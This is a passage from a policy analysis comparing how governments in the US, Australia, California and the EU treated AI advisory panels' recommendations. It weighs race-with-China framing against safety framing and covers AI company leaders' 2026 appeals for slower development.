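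The administration was cutting advisory committees in general, so the board's end is weak evidence that officials objected to its advice. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) records an executive order from that February telling departments to identify unnecessary committees. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) cites an analysis by the journal Nature that found the second Trump administration had ended more than 100 science-focused federal committees, including one on long COVID.

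### A committee without meetings

The administration could not end the National AI Advisory Committee in the same way. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the commerce secretary "shall" establish the committee, so only Congress can abolish it.

The committee's members had tried to be useful to the new president. On 28 January 2025 they approved a draft report with recommendations in ten areas, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Their first general priority was American competitiveness and innovation. Under Biden, the committee had also worked a lot on civil rights and police use of AI.

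In the draft, NAIAC (2025) credited Trump with signing the law that created the committee in December 2019, but that law was part of the 2021 NDAA, which Trump had vetoed.

The committee now seems to be inactive. As of July 2026, its official NIST web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, announced no meetings and named no members, although it invited nominations. Future members may have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan, including innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. The committee's earlier reports remain archived, and a later administration could revive the committee without a new law.

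In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). These groups may be able to influence Clayton, but talking to him does not give them a seat on a panel that publishes its own advice.

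### Australia's guardrails

Australia's government set aside its experts' main proposal but did not dismiss any of them. In early 2024 it appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. That September the government published a proposal for ten guardrails. They would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to manage its risks, test it, keep people in control, let those affected challenge decisions and check their own compliance. The government also planned a permanent advisory body, with members from civil society, industry and universities, to build on the group's work.

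The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 abandoned the mandatory guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, call this "a major reversal". The government decided that existing law was adequate and that minor changes could deal with particular harms. The plan also did not mention the permanent advisory body. According to Startup Daily, it emerged within about a week that the government had dropped the body.

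Officials had taken 15 months to reach that decision. If pressed, they were to say that the search for candidates had been rigorous, according to talking points quoted by Australia's ABC News. The government also said it could get expertise elsewhere, such as from inquiries by the Productivity Commission, a permanent body that advises on economic policy. In 2025 that commission had urged the government to put the guardrails on hold, warning that they might limit AI's A$116 billion economic potential. The EU had also turned towards advice about growth.

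Some of the work survives as guidance. In 2024 the government issued a voluntary standard that shared nine of its ten guardrails with the mandatory proposal, and in October 2025 it condensed them into six recommended practices. Under the plan, a new AI Safety Institute will also monitor and test AI systems and share information about their risks, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Its staff will probably understand the technology better than a part-time panel could, but they work for the government, so they are less free than outside experts to criticise its policy in public. Toby Walsh, a member of the expert group, fears that Australia is missing a brief opportunity to regulate AI. If the institute finds a system dangerous, officials will have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as consumer protection, to make the company fix it.

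## Whether race framing travels further than safety priorities

Australia's government dropped its guardrails after economists warned about lost growth. The NSCAI's largest success was public money for chip factories that would help the United States stay ahead of China. These cases suggest that governments prefer advice about winning to advice about preventing harm. Researchers worried about race rhetoric before most of the AI panels existed.

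*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented in early 2018, started much of the academic debate. It described three dangers. Talk of a race could discourage cooperation and careful discussion of risks, even if nobody was racing. A real race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and could make conflict between countries more likely. The winner might gain dangerous power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation. They warned about what race rhetoric might do but did not measure whether it persuaded politicians.

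### What gets legislators' attention

Two political scientists at Purdue University came closer to measuring this. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a late 2021 experiment in which they and a think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story about AI, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only introduced the think tank.

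The messages also differed in framing. Some dealt with economic and geopolitical issues, such as growing competition between the United States and China, while others dealt with social and ethical ones, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the material, registered for a webinar or attended one.

Stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. Legislators engaged as much with the ethical messages as with the economic and geopolitical ones, regardless of party.

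This is the best available evidence on the question, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the result. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* was also preregistered, according to its abstract. But clicking on a link is a much smaller commitment than voting for a bill. The experiment also grouped rivalry with China and economic growth together, so it cannot isolate the effect of race framing. State legislators have no responsibility for defence, which may make them less interested in China than members of Congress are.

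In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) used keyword lists to sort 1,477 posts about AI that members of Congress published on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. International competition came up in 187 posts, ethics in 413 and economic innovation in 417, and a post could count under more than one theme. Competition and ethics both started near zero, but competition grew to about a quarter of the posts and ethics to about half.

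Schiff also compared these posts with 4.9 million from the public. In weeks when the public posted unusually often about AI, members of Congress posted about it roughly 22 per cent more than their average. There was a similar link for innovation, but no clear link for ethics or competition. Schiff suggests that members of Congress may rely on experts for military and geopolitical questions. If so, the NSCAI, which began work in 2019, was the kind of body they would have listened to.

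However, posting about ethics commits a politician to very little. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff concludes that advocates of AI ethics won a remarkable amount of attention in US federal policy, but that policymakers added their concerns to a strategy that still had mainly economic and geopolitical aims. The Twitter data end in 2019, before Congress debated its largest bills on competition with China, so the balance may have changed since.

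### National security as an argument against rules

Two papers from 2025 argue that national security language does more than compete with safety for attention. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. For example, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

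In Abiri's analysis, the belief makes sense only if three things are true:

- A country that moves faster for a while will keep its lead.
- Safety rules slow innovation considerably.
- Getting ahead without the rules makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes all three. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules might not last long. Abiri shows clearly that officials and companies used the race as an argument against regulation, but gives less evidence that the argument succeeded. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected one of the leading examples, the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

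Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare military AI with nuclear power to examine how much risk a society is willing to accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. The United States worked out these limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now use a supposed race with China as a reason to abandon such limits.

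Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. An advisory commission is supposed to work in much the same way, but its members find it harder to keep to that role when their employers sell the technology.

Khlaaf and Myers West criticise some AI safety organisations as well as the military. They accuse those organisations of using speculation about human extinction to replace established engineering standards with vaguer ones. Their argument is conceptual and historical, and does not measure the effect of race rhetoric on any particular decision. But Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Pentagon, which put speed first, closely resembles what they had warned about.

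### The case for race framing

The best argument for race framing is that the rivalry is real, as China's stated goals and DeepSeek's progress show. The shrinking gap that Abiri cites makes a permanent American lead less likely, but it also makes Chinese competition harder to dismiss. An advisory panel on national security needs to take China into account.

Race framing can also attract money and bipartisan support. No safety recommendation from the AI panels appears to have led to funding on the scale of the CHIPS Act's subsidies. Some of the support for racing can go to safety, as with the military testing that the NSCAI recommended. Fear of Chinese spies is also a reason to pay for stronger security at AI companies.

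A lead in AI could make it easier to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian governments, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down further. On this view, export controls that preserve the lead also give American companies more time to make their models safe.

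The argument's weakness is that nobody has to use the extra time for safety. A government that has spent years telling voters it must win may struggle to explain why it is now slowing down. The first danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe also remains, since talk of a race may convince the other side to race too.

### Twelve recommendations compared

The table compares 12 recommendations from five panels. The sample is small, and it is not random because it consists of well-documented proposals whose outcomes are reasonably clear. Seven of the 12 come from the NSCAI. "Framing" here means the main purpose of each recommendation.

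| Recommendation | Framing | Vehicle | Cost | Main opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center to report to the defense secretary (NSCAI) | Race | 2021 NDAA | Almost none | Little known | Adopted in part |
| Subsidies for chip factories (NSCAI) | Race | 2021 NDAA and CHIPS Act | $39 billion of public money | Most House Republicans | Adopted |
| Export controls on chip equipment (NSCAI) | Race | Executive rules | Lost sales for American suppliers | Parts of the chip industry | Adopted |
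| $32 billion a year for AI research (NSCAI) | Race | None | $32 billion a year of public money | Other claims on the budget | Not adopted |
| AGI programme (USCC) | Race | None | Not stated, but probably very large | Eric Schmidt, among others | Not adopted |
| More visas for skilled workers (NSCAI) | Race | None | Little public money | Opponents of immigration | Not adopted |
| Better testing of military AI (NSCAI) | Safety | 2026 NDAA | Pentagon staff time | Little known | Adopted in part |
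| Human control of nuclear launch, with similar commitments from Russia and China (NSCAI) | Safety | Joint statement with China | Almost none | Russia did not join | Adopted in part |
| Transparency and incident reporting (California) | Safety | SB 53 | Modest, for large developers | OpenAI and other companies | Adopted, with gaps |
| Outside evaluation (California) | Safety | SB 53 | Higher, for large developers | Technology companies | Reduced to disclosure |
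| Compulsory checks on high-risk AI (AI HLEG) | Safety | AI Act | High, for companies | Industry groups | Adopted in 2024, then delayed |
| Mandatory guardrails (Australia) | Safety | None | For developers and users | Productivity Commission | Dropped |

Governments at least partly adopted three of the six race recommendations in the table and five of the six safety ones. This does not prove that safety recommendations are adopted more often in general, because a different choice of rows could easily reverse the result. But the table does not support the idea that race recommendations usually succeed and safety ones usually fail.

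The 13 NSCAI recommendations traced earlier allow a slightly fairer comparison, since they all came from one panel. Of the nine race recommendations, the government adopted two fully and three in part, and did not adopt the other four. It adopted all four safety recommendations in part. The race recommendations therefore had more extreme outcomes. The safety recommendations did moderately well, probably because they asked for less.

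The NSCAI figures are also limited because the commission presented almost everything it proposed, including testing, as part of a strategy for staying ahead of China. The figures can show which kinds of proposals Congress and the executive branch accepted from a panel that used race framing, but not whether they would have accepted the same proposals from a report about safety.

### Other explanations

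One possible explanation is that race recommendations had a better legislative vehicle, because proposals about competition with China suit the armed services committees, which write the NDAA. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Proposals on military testing and civil liberties also became law through the NDAA, while those for a digital service academy and visas never got into a bill that passed, even though they were meant to help the United States compete.

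A proposal can fail even when it is attached to a bill that is likely to pass. Supporters of overriding state AI laws presented the idea as a way to beat China and tried to attach it to both a budget bill and the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. Both attempts failed because many states and members of both parties objected.

Cost is another explanation, since safety rules impose costs on companies that can afford lobbyists, whereas race recommendations often bring those companies money. The clearest test is SB 53, because the same panel recommended both transparency and outside evaluation for the same purpose. Both went into the bill, but outside evaluation, the more intrusive of the two, was reduced to a disclosure requirement. Export controls are an exception, because the government imposed them even though they were expensive for American companies. Lam Research, which makes chip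 equipment, expected the October 2022 controls to reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Officials may therefore be more willing to accept costs to industry when they see a threat from China.

Framing may have little effect of its own. Congress told the NSCAI to advance AI, Gavin Newsom asked for guardrails and Keir Starmer wanted growth. Each received the kind of advice they had requested and adopted much of it. If the same people choose the frame and decide what to adopt, the policies they adopt will match the frame even if a report's wording persuades nobody. The Schiffs' experiment avoids this problem, and it found no advantage for economic and geopolitical messages.

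### Three cases that do not fit

The USCC's proposed AGI programme was framed more purely as a race than any other proposal, but Congress does not appear to have created it. The NSCAI's chip proposals focused just as much on China, but the chip industry wanted the money and there were bills that could provide it.

SB 53 became law without any appeal to competition with China, on the advice of a panel that argued from cases such as the tobacco industry. But California may have been likely to pass such a law whatever its experts wrote. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) finds that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states are leading on AI legislation, and California is wealthy and strongly Democratic.

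The EU's AI Act is the largest counterexample. Sharma's *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains that the original proposal only required companies to tell people when a system was trying to read their emotions, along with some privacy protections. Campaigners argued that the technology had no scientific basis because facial expressions do not reliably reveal what people feel. The final Act banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, though Sharma notes that the exemptions for law enforcement are fairly wide.

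American groups made similar objections, and the Brookings Institution recommended a ban for federal law enforcement. Yet Sharma found no major policy on the subject from Congress or the executive branch. One important difference is that European campaigners could ask Parliament to amend a bill already under negotiation, and the Americans had no equivalent bill.

The EU later delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, partly because of advice about competitiveness, and Australia dropped its guardrails for similar reasons. Arguments about competition may be more effective at delaying safety rules than at winning approval for new programmes. But these arguments were more about growth and the burden of regulation than about defeating China, and they can also fail, as the American attempts to block state laws show.

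### Measures that fit both framings

A government does not always have to choose between safety and national security. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the American debate as a winner-takes-all race in which cautious people can seem unpatriotic. But its tool for analysing AI policies scores safety and national security separately, because one policy can pursue both.

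Concerns about the AI race and about safety both support securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it. A panel concerned with the race would worry that theft would give China the results of years of American work, while one concerned with safety would worry that thieves could remove the model's safeguards. SB 53, a state safety law, requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The 2026 NDAA, a defence bill, requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI it buys, including model weights.

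Government testing of AI models has also continued under a different framing. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and foreign competition. The centre still tests models, and it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September.

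But the two framings support different kinds of testing. Officials worried about China have good reason to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, but less reason to check whether it discriminates against job applicants. They may also want to keep the results secret, while people who want to hold companies to account usually want them published.

A government that puts safety first and one that believes it is losing a race can both support testing a model before release. Their hardest disagreement is over what to do if the model fails. The first will want to delay the release, while the second may decide to use the model anyway. A law that requires tests without specifying what happens after a failure postpones this disagreement.

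### The company leaders' appeals of 2026

In 2026 many of the people building the most advanced models began asking for limits. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on a letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who wanted the US government to be able to slow AI development if necessary.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. According to Berkowitz, the heads of three of Anthropic's main competitors supported its direction within nine hours: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They did not agree on what "slow" meant or how outside evaluators would work.

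Congress did not respond with a law. A group of 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). The House instead left early and did not plan to return until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on what to pass and reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. When the executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

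The company leaders tried again on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on using AI to improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits on AI capability and prove that their safeguards worked before exceeding each one. Hassabis supported British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control.

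David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models could not. This objection is reasonable for rules that apply to every model, but weaker for rules that cover only the most capable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports that the plan was coolly received outside Anthropic.

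These events partly test the idea that safety recommendations fail because companies oppose them. If company opposition were the whole explanation, support from the leading laboratories should have made a law much easier to pass. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, but that is very little time for Congress, and the House was away for much of it. Companies' support for regulation in general may also disappear once a bill sets specific duties. Still, the autumn's events suggest that a hostile president and the lack of a legislative vehicle can stop safety proposals even when large companies ask for them.

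The appeals also combine race and safety framings. Amodei wants safety talks with China and continued export controls, and rejects a complete pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also praises the White House, which usually talks about winning, for the safety measure of establishing a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, use national security as a reason for Congress, rather than the states, to take the lead in controlling AI. Abiri had described similar language as an argument against regulation. Such language could now help Congress pass a federal safety law, but it could also help opponents override SB 53, California's law, before a federal law exists to replace it.
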